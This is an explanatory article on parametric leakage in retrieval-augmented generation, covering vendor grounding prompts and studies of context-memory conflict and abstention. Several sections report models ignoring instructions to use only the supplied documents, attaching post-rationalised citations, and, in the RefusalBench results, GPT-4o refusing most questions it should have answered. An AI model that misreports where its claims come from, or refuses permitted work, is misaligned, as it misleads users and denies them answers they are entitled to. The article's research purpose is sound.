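# Why language models add their own knowledge when told to answer only from supplied documents

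## What an instruction to use only the documents asks of a model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering systems around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and puts them into the prompt, the text the model works from. The model then writes an answer. Companies use RAG for customer support, staff policies, contracts and other subjects where the answer should come from particular documents.

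A model given documents has two sources of information. One is the context, which is the passages in the prompt. The other is its parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what it learned in training and holds in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers who want answers from the context alone usually put a grounding instruction in the prompt, telling the model to use only the supplied documents. If the model still adds information from memory, this is called parametric leakage, even when the added information is correct.

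### One request from question to answer

Splunk, a software company with tools for monitoring AI applications, illustrates the problem with the example of a user who asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The system finds a passage that gives the tower's location and designer, but no date. It answers with the location, the designer, the year 1889 and some visitor statistics. The year is correct, but it isn't in the passage.

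The model adds the year at the last step of the request, after the earlier steps have failed to supply it. Before any question arrives, the developer cuts the documents into passages and indexes them. The system then searches the index for passages related to the question. Aalto University's course page *Reference Text and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists search by keyword, search by embedding, and mixtures of the two. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Embedding search can find related passages that share few or no keywords with the question, as OpenAI's *Retrieval* explains. But it measures only similarity, so a passage about who designed the Eiffel Tower can rank at the top for a question about when the work ended, even if it doesn't contain the answer. Fetching more passages makes it more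 likely that one of them does. Amazon Web Services' tutorial *Managed RAG with Custom Prompting* lets the developer fetch up to 100.

Next, ordinary software assembles the prompt. The tutorial's template has a placeholder for the search results, which the software replaces with the passages before the model receives the prompt. AWS's *New RAG template (with guardrails)* shows a complete prompt: an instruction, the documents, a further instruction, the conversation so far, some security rules and the question. Tags separate the parts, but the model receives them all as one run of text. In the Eiffel Tower example, that text could be just an instruction to use only the passage, the two sentences "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company designed it.", and the question. In newer systems the model may start the search itself, and OpenAI, for example, offers file search as a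 tool that developers can make available to GPT-6.2 Astra. The passages still reach the model as text.

The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Google's *Prompt design strategies* describes two stages. First, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that might come next. Then a decoding rule picks either the most likely token or a random one, weighted by the probabilities. In Google's example, the token after "The dog jumped over the" has a probability of 0.77 of being "fence", 0.12 of being "ledge" and 0.03 of being "blanket". The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats both stages until the answer ends.

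Suppose the model's answer about the tower so far reads "Builders finished it in". The next token depends on both the whole prompt and the model's weights. The passage doesn't give a year, but the model was trained on many texts about the tower, so it assigns "1889" a high probability. The grounding instruction was most likely to work at the start of the answer, by making an opening such as "The document does not give" more probable. After "Builders finished it in", almost any sensible continuation needs a year.

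An instruction to use only the documents is more text for the model to condition on. It shifts the probabilities of the model's outputs, sometimes by a great deal, but it does not disable what the model learned in training. The model reads the instruction using the same weights that store facts such as dates.

An instruction to use only the supplied text can still work very well. The Aalto course page gives a model a made-up creation myth, asks for the capital of Finland, and tells it to reply "Insufficient information" if the text has no answer. The model gives exactly that reply, though it must have learned in training that the capital is Helsinki. Declining to answer because the context does not support an answer is called abstention. Splunk reports the same outcome for the Eiffel Tower after tightening its prompt. Both are single examples chosen to teach a technique, so they show that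 the instruction can work but not how often it does. The Aalto page warns that asking for answers from a document does not guarantee that the model complies. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also warns about contexts that contradict the real world. If a prompt says that crabs are made-up animals, for instance, the model "may revert to its training data" and treat them as real.

### The wordings that developers recommend

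OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic all publish grounding instructions for their customers to copy or adapt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, written for an older model but still in the company's documentation, includes the instruction "Only use the documents in the provided External Context". If the answer is missing, the model must reply "I don't have the information needed to answer that", even if the user insists. Google's version calls the model a "strictly grounded assistant" and forbids it to use its "own knowledge or common sense". If the context does not explicitly contain the exact answer, the model must state that the information is not available.

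Amazon's pages differ on whether to tell the model to admit when it can't answer. The default prompt in the AWS tutorial asks for an answer "using only information from the search results" and tells the model to say if it could not find an exact one. The template with guardrails also tells the model to admit when it doesn't know. AWS's *Provide supporting text*, on Amazon's own Nova models, recommends the line "DO NOT USE INFORMATION THAT IS NOT IN REFERENCE TEXTS!" without any such instruction. That page presents reference texts as a way to keep the model from hallucinating "or refusing to answer", as if a refusal were also a fault. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises developers to tell the model to use only the provided documents "and not its general knowledge". Permission to say "I don't know" is a separate tip on the same page, so a developer could easily copy one without the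 other.

A rule for missing answers matters because a model given only a prohibition is told not to supply a date from memory, for example, but not what to write instead. A set reply in the prompt gives it exact words to use when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

Some of these wordings are impossible to follow literally, because a model needs what it learned in training to read English and to recognise that "designed" and "completed" are different events. The developer wants the model to use its weights for language and reasoning but not for facts, and the line between the two is hard to draw. Google's guide draws it in two different places. It warns that a blanket "do not infer" can make the model fail at basic logic or arithmetic, and suggests permitting calculations and deductions "based strictly on the provided text". Yet its strictly grounded wording includes "Do not assume or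 infer from the provided facts". If the passage said that construction began in January 1887 and took two years and two months, a model asked for the completion year should work out 1889 under the permissive wording, but report that the information is not available under the strict one. OpenAI leaves the choice to the developer and supplies an alternative instruction that lets the model use "some of your own knowledge" when the question needs it and the model is confident.

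The companies also disagree about where the instruction should go. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 performed best with instructions both before and after a long context, and that placing them before worked better than placing them after if they appeared only once. Google advises putting prohibitions at the end, because Gemini 3 may ignore them if they come too early in a complex prompt.

OpenAI's later guides rely less on flat commands. *Using GPT-5.5* reserves words like "never" and "only" for rules with no exceptions, and asks developers to define what needs support, how much evidence is enough and what happens when there is none. *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to OpenAI's newest models, contains no documents-only wording. The company's separate guide to citations includes the instruction "Never cite outside knowledge or outside authorities", but that governs only what the model may cite. A model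 could obey it and still add 1889 without a citation.

### Truth, support and provenance

People often confuse three questions about the date 1889 in the answer. The first is whether it is true. The second is whether the context supports it, meaning that the passage, read alone, shows it to be true. The third is its provenance, meaning whether it came from the context. The table varies the example to separate these questions, using 1899 as a wrong date.

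| Date in the passage | Date in the answer | True? | Supported by the passage? | Taken from the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1889 | yes | no | no |
| none | 1899 | no | no | no |
| 1889 | 1889 | yes | yes | impossible to tell |
| 1899, a misprint | 1899 | no | yes | almost certainly |
| 1899, a misprint | 1889 | yes | no | almost certainly not |

A model that confidently answers 1899 when the passage doesn't give that date has fabricated the answer, since neither the context nor the facts support it. If the passage misprints the date as 1899 and the model repeats it, the model has followed the grounding instruction, but the user gets a wrong date. Google's strict wording deliberately blurs the distinction between unsupported and false by telling the model to treat anything the context does not mention as "completely untruthful". Under that rule, the correct date, 1889, counts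 as untrue whenever the passage omits it. The rule may be a sensible way to get compliance, but it is inaccurate about true facts that the passage leaves out.

A citation is better evidence that a document supports a sentence than that the model drew the sentence from it. Anthropic guarantees that the citations from its citation feature contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, so a reader who follows one will find a real passage. But the model may not have used that passage to write the sentence. It can write the date 1889 from memory, then find a passage that agrees and attach it, which is called a post-rationalised citation.

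Splunk objects to added facts even when they are correct, because the user cannot check them against the documents or tell them apart from the facts that do come from them. This hardly matters for the Eiffel Tower's completion date, which is the same in every reference book, but rules differ from company to company. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* includes a sample service agreement that renews for a year at a time unless the customer gives written notice "before the deadline". The excerpt does not give the deadline. A customer who asks for it might be told sixty days, an ordinary figure for contracts of this kind, and miss the real date if this company requires ninety. The correct sentences around the sixty-day figure would make it look as if it came from the agreement. Audits of real products have found unsupported answers in law and other fields.

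A model's memory also goes out of date. Google's *プロンプト設計戦略*, the Japanese edition of its prompt design guide, recommends telling Gemini 3 Flash that the year is 2026 and that its knowledge stops in January 2025. If a rule changed between those dates, the model can get it right only from the context.

### Four situations

How much of this a reader can see depends on how the context relates to what the model already knows. The context may contradict the model's memory, agree with it, contain only part of the answer, or lack the answer. In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) calls a contradiction between context and memory a context-memory conflict. She also mentions richer relations in which the two complement or support each other.

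A model's use of memory is easiest to detect when the document contradicts what the model remembers. If the passage has the misprinted 1899 and the model answers 1889, it has departed from the passage and probably relied on memory. If it answers 1899, it almost certainly took that from the passage. Augenstein reports that such conflicts are rare in passages that systems actually retrieve.

When the passage lacks the answer, as in Splunk's example, a compliant model abstains. If the model gives a date instead, comparing its answer with the passage shows that the date did not come from the passage, but not whether the model remembered it or made it up. To find that out, someone has to check the date against the facts.

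Added knowledge is harder to catch when the documents support only part of the answer. If the question becomes "Who designed the Eiffel Tower, and when was it finished?", the same passage gives the designer but not the date. The model should name the designer and say that the date is missing, since declining to answer at all would leave out something the documents support. A model that adds its own knowledge gives both in one sentence. The passage supports the part about the designer, so a reader has to check each claim separately to find that the date is unsupported.

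All these checks require the passages. The service in the AWS tutorial returns them to the developer along with the answer. A user who sees only the answer can't check for any of these situations.

When a supplied document agrees with what a model remembers, a reader can't tell from the answer which source the model used, even with the document in hand. For example, OpenAI's sample agreement lets a customer terminate on thirty days' notice unless a customer-specific addendum overrides it, and thirty days is also a very common notice period. A model that answers "thirty days" may have read the line or supplied the usual figure, and testing it on that agreement would never reveal which. This is arguably harmless as long as the two agree, since the answer is true and the document supports it. The difference would show only with a customer whose addendum sets another period. Experimenters create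 the same situation deliberately by editing a document until it disagrees with what the model learned in training.

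## Experiments where the document contradicts what the model knows

To find out whether a model takes an answer from the document or from memory, researchers create conflicts like the misprinted date for the Eiffel Tower. They choose a question that the model can already answer, replace the answer in a passage with a false one, and ask the question with the altered passage in the prompt. Then they check whether the model gives the false answer or the true one.

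Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote software that makes these changes automatically. It finds questions whose answer is a person, a date, a number, an organisation or a place, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another name or value, usually of the same type. In one example, it replaced Germany with Taiwan in a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

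The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. They then counted how often it gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. Their main measure is the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model reads 100 altered passages and gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. Its memorisation ratio is 20 ÷ (20 + 50), or 29%. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, although they are also failures.

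A model trained on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with passages, went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time. A model trained on NewsQA, whose questions are about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises the result as about 47%, but the rates vary too widely for one figure to describe them well.

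These models were versions of T5, an older Google model, which the researchers had trained to answer questions from passages. No prompt told them to use the passage alone, so answering from memory did not break an instruction. Their training partly explains why they did it. Some of the training passages, which came from a search system, did not contain the answer, so a model could do well by memorising answers. The memorisation ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on worse search results, and fell when every training passage contained the answer. Larger models also relied on memory more. On questions like those in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

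### How the quality of the passage changes the result

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result with chat models. They suspected that swapping words made passages too easy to disbelieve. When London replaced Washington in a sentence about the American capital, the sentence still mentioned the USA and the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington. So the researchers had ChatGPT write a new passage for each false answer. ChatGPT invented a royal palace in Néma, a town in Mauritania, and an entry on the French government's website to support the claim that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France.

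The models that had resisted the swapped words accepted most of the fluent passages. The researchers tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. When given two fluent false passages, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7%, GPT-4 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 15.8%. Jeripity Venkata contrasts the 47% with a 96% rate of following the document, which probably comes from ChatGPT's result. Xie and colleagues also read 50 answers in which a model had kept to its memory. In 34, the passage was ambiguous, the question gave away the answer, or the false claim defied common sense, such as that snow is black.

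The contrast between 47% and 96% is weak evidence about passage quality, because the two studies also used different kinds of model, and only the later one offered a choice of answers. The comparison within the later study is much stronger evidence, because the same models read both kinds of passage. That study's prompt told the models to answer from the given information "and your knowledge", so they followed false passages even though they were free to reject them.

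Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, presented false claims to 31 open models both as single sentences, such as one naming London as the capital of Poland, and as fluent passages of about 120 tokens. Every model followed the passages more often than the sentences. The median difference was 19 percentage points, and the range was 1 to 57.

Coherence may not be the whole explanation, though. When Fouilhé and colleagues simply repeated the false sentence once, every model in the Pythia family followed it 85 to 97% of the time. A fluent passage usually repeats its claim too, as the one about Néma does, so some of its advantage may come from repetition. *MemoReason* (2026) similarly objects that regenerating whole passages for a test can also change the sentence structure, the position of the evidence and the reasoning the question requires.

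In practice, companies supply documents to correct a model's mistakes. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, therefore collected questions that models got wrong from memory and gave the models real passages with the right answer. In one example, a model answered from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the passage gave cholera. Three open models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and question set. They were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it also appeared in the passage.

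This is the most reassuring of the older results, but the choice of questions probably helped, because a model that gets a fact wrong may not have learned it firmly, so the passage has less to override. About a fifth of the answers changed from one wrong answer to another, which means the models dropped the answers they remembered but didn't read the passage correctly.

Accurate passages can also make a model stop giving a correct answer, so a test of false passages needs accurate ones for comparison to show how much of the loss comes from the false information. Yigit-Sert (2026) found in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* that GPT-4o lost 56.8% of its correct answers after reading three false passages, but also lost 37.8% after reading three passages from Wikipedia.

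### Five recent models and a single false sentence

*Three Regimes* is the fullest recent experiment of this kind. Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because they tested different situations. If the model sees only a document, the quality of the document should matter most. If the model has already given its own answer, how firmly it learned the fact should matter most. If the prompt names the source to use, that instruction should outweigh both.

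The experiment used 450 PopQA questions, five models and 9,970 calls to them. Each false document was one sentence. When the question was who directed the film *Supercock*, the sentence named David Nutter instead of the actual director, Gus Trikonis. In the simplest test, the prompt contained the false sentence and the question, with no instruction about whether to trust the document or memory. In a two-turn test, the model first answered from memory. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question.

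Jeripity Venkata also tried two opposite instructions on 100 of the questions. One told the model to answer "based ONLY on the following document" and to use no prior knowledge. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | False sentence, no instruction | After the model's own answer | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
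|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

The 100% rate under the documents-only instruction is the most relevant figure for RAG, but it is easy to overrate. It seems to exclude answers that named neither person, since a separate breakdown puts the rate only at 91% or higher for each group of facts. More importantly, four of the five models already followed the false sentence at least 96% of the time without any instruction, so the instruction could change almost nothing for them. Only Llama 4 Maverick had much room to improve, and its rate rose from 84.7% on the full set of questions to 100% on the smaller one.

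Telling a model to use its own knowledge is a harder test, because the model has to go against its usual behaviour. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly followed the instruction, but Llama answered from the false sentence about half the time and DeepSeek about 71% of the time. Some of these errors may come from missing knowledge rather than a failure to follow the instruction. With no document, DeepSeek answered only 39.6% of the full set of questions correctly, so it often had no correct answer to recall.

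The 99.1% figure for Claude has the same problem. Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly from memory, so on nearly half of them the false sentence did not contradict a correct answer. Jeripity Venkata checked whether this mattered in a version of the experiment that put the model's earlier answer in the same prompt as the false sentence. Claude followed the false sentence on 93.2% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and 95.4% of those it had answered incorrectly. Missing knowledge therefore explains little of Claude's result, but more of Llama's, where the figures were 56.6% and 83.0%.

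Claude's rate of following the document fell to 85.1% in the two-turn test. Reminding it of its answer in a single prompt had less effect (94.2%), and GPT-5.5 hardly changed (98.2%). Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the model's answer appearing as its own earlier turn in the conversation. But only the two-turn version included a warning that a new source disagreed, which could also have made the models more cautious. DeepSeek followed the document in 53.4% of cases and gave neither answer in another 25.5%, so it kept to its memory only about a fifth of the time.

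The documents in this experiment are much simpler than those in a real RAG system. A sentence that names the director answers a question about the director almost word for word, so the model can obey by copying the name. Most of the questions are about creative works, and some of the false answers are absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The scoring relied on matching strings of at least six characters, so it can miss short surnames. It also can't reliably distinguish a model that accepts the false claim from one that reports it and then rejects it.

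### How well known the fact is

Some facts appear thousands of times in a model's training data and others only a few times. Jeripity Venkata used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of this frequency, and divided the 450 questions into three equal groups by page views. When the false sentence appeared alone, the subject's popularity made little difference except to Llama, which followed the sentence for 94.7% of the obscure facts and 72.0% of the well-known ones.

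How well known a fact was mattered much more once the models had given their own answers. Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of obscure facts but 71.7% of well-known ones. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0%, Llama's from 84.6% to 53.8% and DeepSeek's from 64.4% to 43.4%. (The paper's discussion of safety wrongly gives GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts as 94.6%.) Gemini's rate barely changed, from 96.0% to 94.5%. In a statistical model of the same results, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of page views lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31 to 40%.

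Models were also better at obeying the instruction to use their own knowledge when the facts were well known. Claude followed the false sentence for 11.8% of obscure facts but for none of the well-known ones. Xie and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they gave GPT-4 one passage supporting its memory and another contradicting it. GPT-4's memorisation ratio was about 80% for the most popular subjects.

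Fouilhé and colleagues measured a country's fame by how often its name appears in ordinary text, and found the effect in only 17 of their 31 models. It disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, one of which was the largest model in the study. They suggest this may be because a model trained on enough text learns even rare facts firmly. They had the models complete plain text, without the chat format these models normally receive, so the result may not carry over to chatbots.

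Augenstein reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata looked for this effect in PopQA by counting how often editors had revised each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, but did not find it. However, PopQA consists mostly of facts that never change, such as who directed a film, so it was poorly suited to the test. If Augenstein's result holds for current models, it is a problem for RAG, because developers use documents to keep changeable facts such as prices, office-holders and rules up to date.

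### The kind of task

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that models, even a recent one, followed the document much less often than *Three Regimes* had found. They asked each model the same question in several wordings to identify the answer it gave consistently. They then prepared passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. In one implausible passage, the US Navy adopted a torpedo in 1752, before the United States existed.

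The researchers used these passages in five tasks. The model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, combine the two sources, or answer from two passages that disagreed. In every task except copying, the model explained its reasoning and chose from four options.

Contradictions hardly affected copying, but they made models less accurate at answering questions from the passage, even though the prompt forbade external knowledge. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, was about 31 percentage points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched what it knew. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, scored 87.4% when the passage matched what it knew, 70.2% when the contradiction was plausible and 41.6% when it was implausible. Adding an explanation to the plausible passages raised its score on them to 85.5%.

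The pattern reversed when the models had to answer from memory and ignore the passage. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage and 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, but only 33.7% with a plausible one. Models are more likely to follow a believable passage, even when they should ignore it. This matches what Xie and colleagues found with fluent passages. It also means that making a model rely more on its documents can make it worse at tasks that need its own knowledge.

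Sun and colleagues tried a more forceful instruction on small models, but it did not solve the problem. When the passage contradicted the model's knowledge in a plausible way, Mistral-7B scored 57.8% on the passage-only task if told to "try" to answer from the passage, and 53.9% if told that it must use the passage strictly and exclusively.

GPT-5.2 lost 31 points on the passage-only task, while GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the documents-only test in *Three Regimes*. They are different models, but the tests also differ in difficulty. A model could pass the test in *Three Regimes* by copying a name from one sentence, and contradictions barely affected copying in *Task Matters*. The passage-only task often requires some interpretation. One question is about the most common occupation in Kodimunai, an Indian village. The passage says that many residents work in fields like IT, medicine and education,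 and the expected answer is that group of professions. But "many" does not mean "most", so a careful reader might hesitate. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from unclear passages rather than leakage. Even so, the results of *Three Regimes* are not a good estimate of how models behave with ordinary documents, which are usually longer and less direct than its single sentences.

Sun and colleagues also found that a model's memory can affect the grading of such experiments. Researchers often use a language model to compare answers with a reference answer, and tell it not to check the facts. In one case, a passage recommended home remedies for toothache that included sandpaper and motor oil. The model under test repeated them, and the reference answer was only that home treatment is possible. GPT-4o marked the response as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. It was sensible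 to object to the advice, but doing so broke the grading instructions, and the tested model was marked wrong for an answer that followed its document.

### Whether the model mentions the contradiction

A model that follows a document it has reason to doubt could at least warn the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, do this. They kept only questions that every model reliably answered correctly from memory, then supplied a passage supporting a wrong option and asked the model to choose an option and briefly justify it. Some passages came from earlier experiments, and others were new and covered university-level psychology, economics and health.

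The models chose the passage's answer in most cases on every set of questions except FaithEval, whose passages make openly counterfactual claims. Only about a third of the responses mentioned any conflict. The psychology passages misled the models most often, and the models warned about them least often. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning (the text a model writes before its answer) than in the justification shown to the user. Chat products often hide that reasoning, so a user would not learn that the model had noticed a problem.

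Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks based on documents containing false information. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models, while GPT-5.4 usually did the work and corrected the error. Under a strict grounding instruction, a correction is parametric leakage, but a user who had unknowingly supplied a faulty health leaflet would probably want it. The best behaviour may be to report what the document states and add a separate note that it conflicts with other knowledge, but a rule that permits only the document's contents forbids that note.

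### What a contradiction cannot test

When a document plainly contradicts what recent models learned in training, they usually give the document's answer, though less reliably if the passage is implausible or they have already answered from memory. They may still add their own knowledge when the document doesn't contain the answer, because there is then no answer to copy. For example, if a passage says the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899, the model can follow the instruction by writing 1899, and the passage makes that year more probable. If the passage gives no date, the model has to write that the date is missing, and the text contains no other year to use instead of the one it learned in training.

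The scoring has a similar limitation, because it checks only the value the question asks for. Suppose a model is given the false sentence about *Supercock* and answers "David Nutter, an American television director". *Three Regimes* would count that as following the document, although the sentence doesn't mention his nationality or television. To measure additions like these, researchers have to remove the answer from the document instead of replacing it.

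## Experiments where the document does not contain the answer

Researchers can also test a grounding instruction by asking a question and supplying passages that don't answer it. They delete the answer from a passage, swap in passages about something else, or use search results that happen not to contain the answer. A model that follows the instruction should then abstain. For example, if it is asked when the Eiffel Tower was completed and the passage about the tower leaves out the date, it should not give one.

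What the results mean depends on whether the prompt forbids outside knowledge and whether it tells the model how to decline.

### Deciding whether the passages are enough

It isn't always obvious whether a passage answers a question, so Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined "sufficient context" in *Sufficient Context*. A context is sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. The answer doesn't have to be true. If the question is when the tower was completed, a passage that misprints the date as 1899 is sufficient because it gives a year. A RAG system can therefore apply the definition without knowing the right answer.

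Under this definition, a model may combine facts from the context but may not assume missing ones. The fact that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to determine where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The context would be sufficient if it also included the fact that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

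Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the labels 93% of the time, so they used it to classify the contexts in three public test sets. In one of them, Musique, whose questions require two to four facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient.

The prompt told models to answer "using only the provided search results", but it also required every response to end with "The answer is:" and did not mention the option of declining to answer. When the context was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that took several steps.

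The results on the human-labelled questions were milder. All five models abstained on at least half of the 52 questions with insufficient context, from 50.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 73.1% for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers to 40.4% of these questions and GPT-4o to 15.4%.

GPT-4o looks best on that last measure, but Joren and colleagues count a correct answer as a success even when the context is insufficient. They allow an ideal model to combine the context with its own knowledge, although their prompt told models not to. GPT-4o answered another 23.1% of these questions correctly, so it answered 38.5% in total when the prompt required it to decline them all. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 26.9%, but there were only 52 questions, so the two models differ by six answers.

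On the public test sets, models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Some of these were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and some may be labelling errors. Others needed outside facts. For example, one question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in *Married... with Children*, and the context named the film's actresses but not their television roles. The researchers believe that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers. If so, parametric leakage was common in 2024 even when the prompt forbade it, and the usual measure of accuracy counted the resulting answers as correct.

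Supplying documents also made models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents but on only 18.6% with them. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. Some of this drop is desirable, though, because the documents answered many of the questions.

Giving a model a set reply for missing answers doesn't necessarily stop it from answering. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro to base its answer on supplied Wikipedia pages and to write "Answer not found in the given context" if the pages had no answer. They did not explicitly ban outside knowledge. They supplied only pages that a keyword search had ranked above the first relevant one. These pages shared many words with the question but, according to the test set's labels, did not answer it. The model gave what they call a false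 answer 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples, half of them showing how to decline, made no significant difference.

The 54.3% may be somewhat too high, because a page can contain an answer that nobody has labelled. The result still suggests that pages that nearly answer the question are a hard test for a model. Search systems also tend to return such pages when they fail.

### Passages damaged on purpose

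Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built *RefusalBench* by damaging good passages, so that they could control exactly what was wrong with the evidence. They took 100 questions with one Wikipedia passage each and 100 with ten passages each, of which up to five were relevant. Leading models could answer all of them from the undamaged passages. Four language models then edited the questions or passages, following a catalogue of 176 instructions for introducing a flaw, and the researchers kept an edit only if all four models approved it. The finished test has 1,600 cases with one passage and 1,506 with ten. A human expert checked 180 cases of each type and accepted 93.1% of those with one passage and 88.3% of those with ten.

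Each flaw comes in three strengths. A model should still answer at the weakest strength, which leaves the question answerable, and refuse at the other two. The single-passage test used a strict prompt that included the instruction "You must not use any external knowledge or prior training" and listed a refusal code for each kind of flaw.

The table shows how often models answered questions that they should have refused, averaged over nine leading models of 2024 and 2025.

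| Flaw | Example | Answered anyway, one passage (%) | Answered anyway, ten passages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The question asks who the CEO is, but the passage describes only the company's products | 11.5 | 56.9 |
| Contradiction | Revenue is $10 million in one sentence and $12 million in another | 12.3 | 44.2 |
| Ambiguity | The question asks about "the company", but the passage mentions two | 50.1 | 32.4 |
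| False premise | The question asks why a company's Mars division failed, but it has no such division | 4.3 | 11.9 |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary of fifty employees, but the passage gives two salaries | 5.7 | 52.8 |
| Request for an opinion | The question asks whether a share is a good investment, but the passage gives only its price | 9.5 | 33.3 |

The row for missing information is the closest to the Eiffel Tower example. Models usually noticed that the answer was absent when they had a single passage, but they answered more than half the time when they had ten. Muhamed and colleagues did not trace where those answers came from. A model might have remembered the fact, guessed it, or found it in a passage that the editing had missed. Faulty test cases explain only some of the result, since the human expert rejected 4 of the 30 ten-passage cases of this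 kind that were checked.

The researchers' main finding is that no model reached 50% refusal accuracy with ten passages. A refusal counts as accurate only if the model also gives the right reason, so a model that declines because information is missing fails if the flaw assigned by the test was the wrong level of detail. For the ten-passage test, the next table separates refusals given for the wrong reason from failures to refuse.

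| Model | Refused for the right reason (%) | Answered when it should have refused (%) | Refused when it should have answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.4 | 29.7 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 45.9 | 35.4 | 42.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.7 | 37.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 39.9 | 6.0 | 89.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 36.1 | 47.0 | 26.4 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 35.5 | 10.0 | 79.6 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 27.9 | 53.7 | 20.7 |
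| GPT-4.1 | 27.8 | 47.1 | 28.7 |
| o4-mini | 26.2 | 47.9 | 32.9 |

GPT-4o refused 94% of the questions it should have refused, but its refusal accuracy was only 39.9% because it usually gave the wrong reason. It also refused 89.1% of the questions it should have answered. Nova Pro behaved similarly. Nova Premier was overconfident, answering more than half of the questions it should have refused, and o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet answered nearly half. No model had low rates of both wrongly refusing and wrongly answering.

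The answerable questions in this test all contain a slight flaw, such as a small discrepancy between numbers, which the editing models introduced to provoke refusals. The figures for excessive caution therefore don't describe ordinary use, where GPT-4o would presumably refuse far fewer questions.

The results were better with one passage. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%, but even it refused 32.2% of the questions it should have answered. Most of the nine models answered only 10 to 16% of the questions they should have refused. GPT-4o answered 4.3% and o4-mini 21.5%.

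### A small model that always abstained

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that he had compressed to run on a computer with 8 GB of memory. He told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. When he gave it three true passages about unrelated subjects, the model abstained in all 147 runs.

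When Fasolino removed the passages and told the model to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Its abstentions were therefore not caused by ignorance, a possibility that usually makes abstentions hard to interpret.

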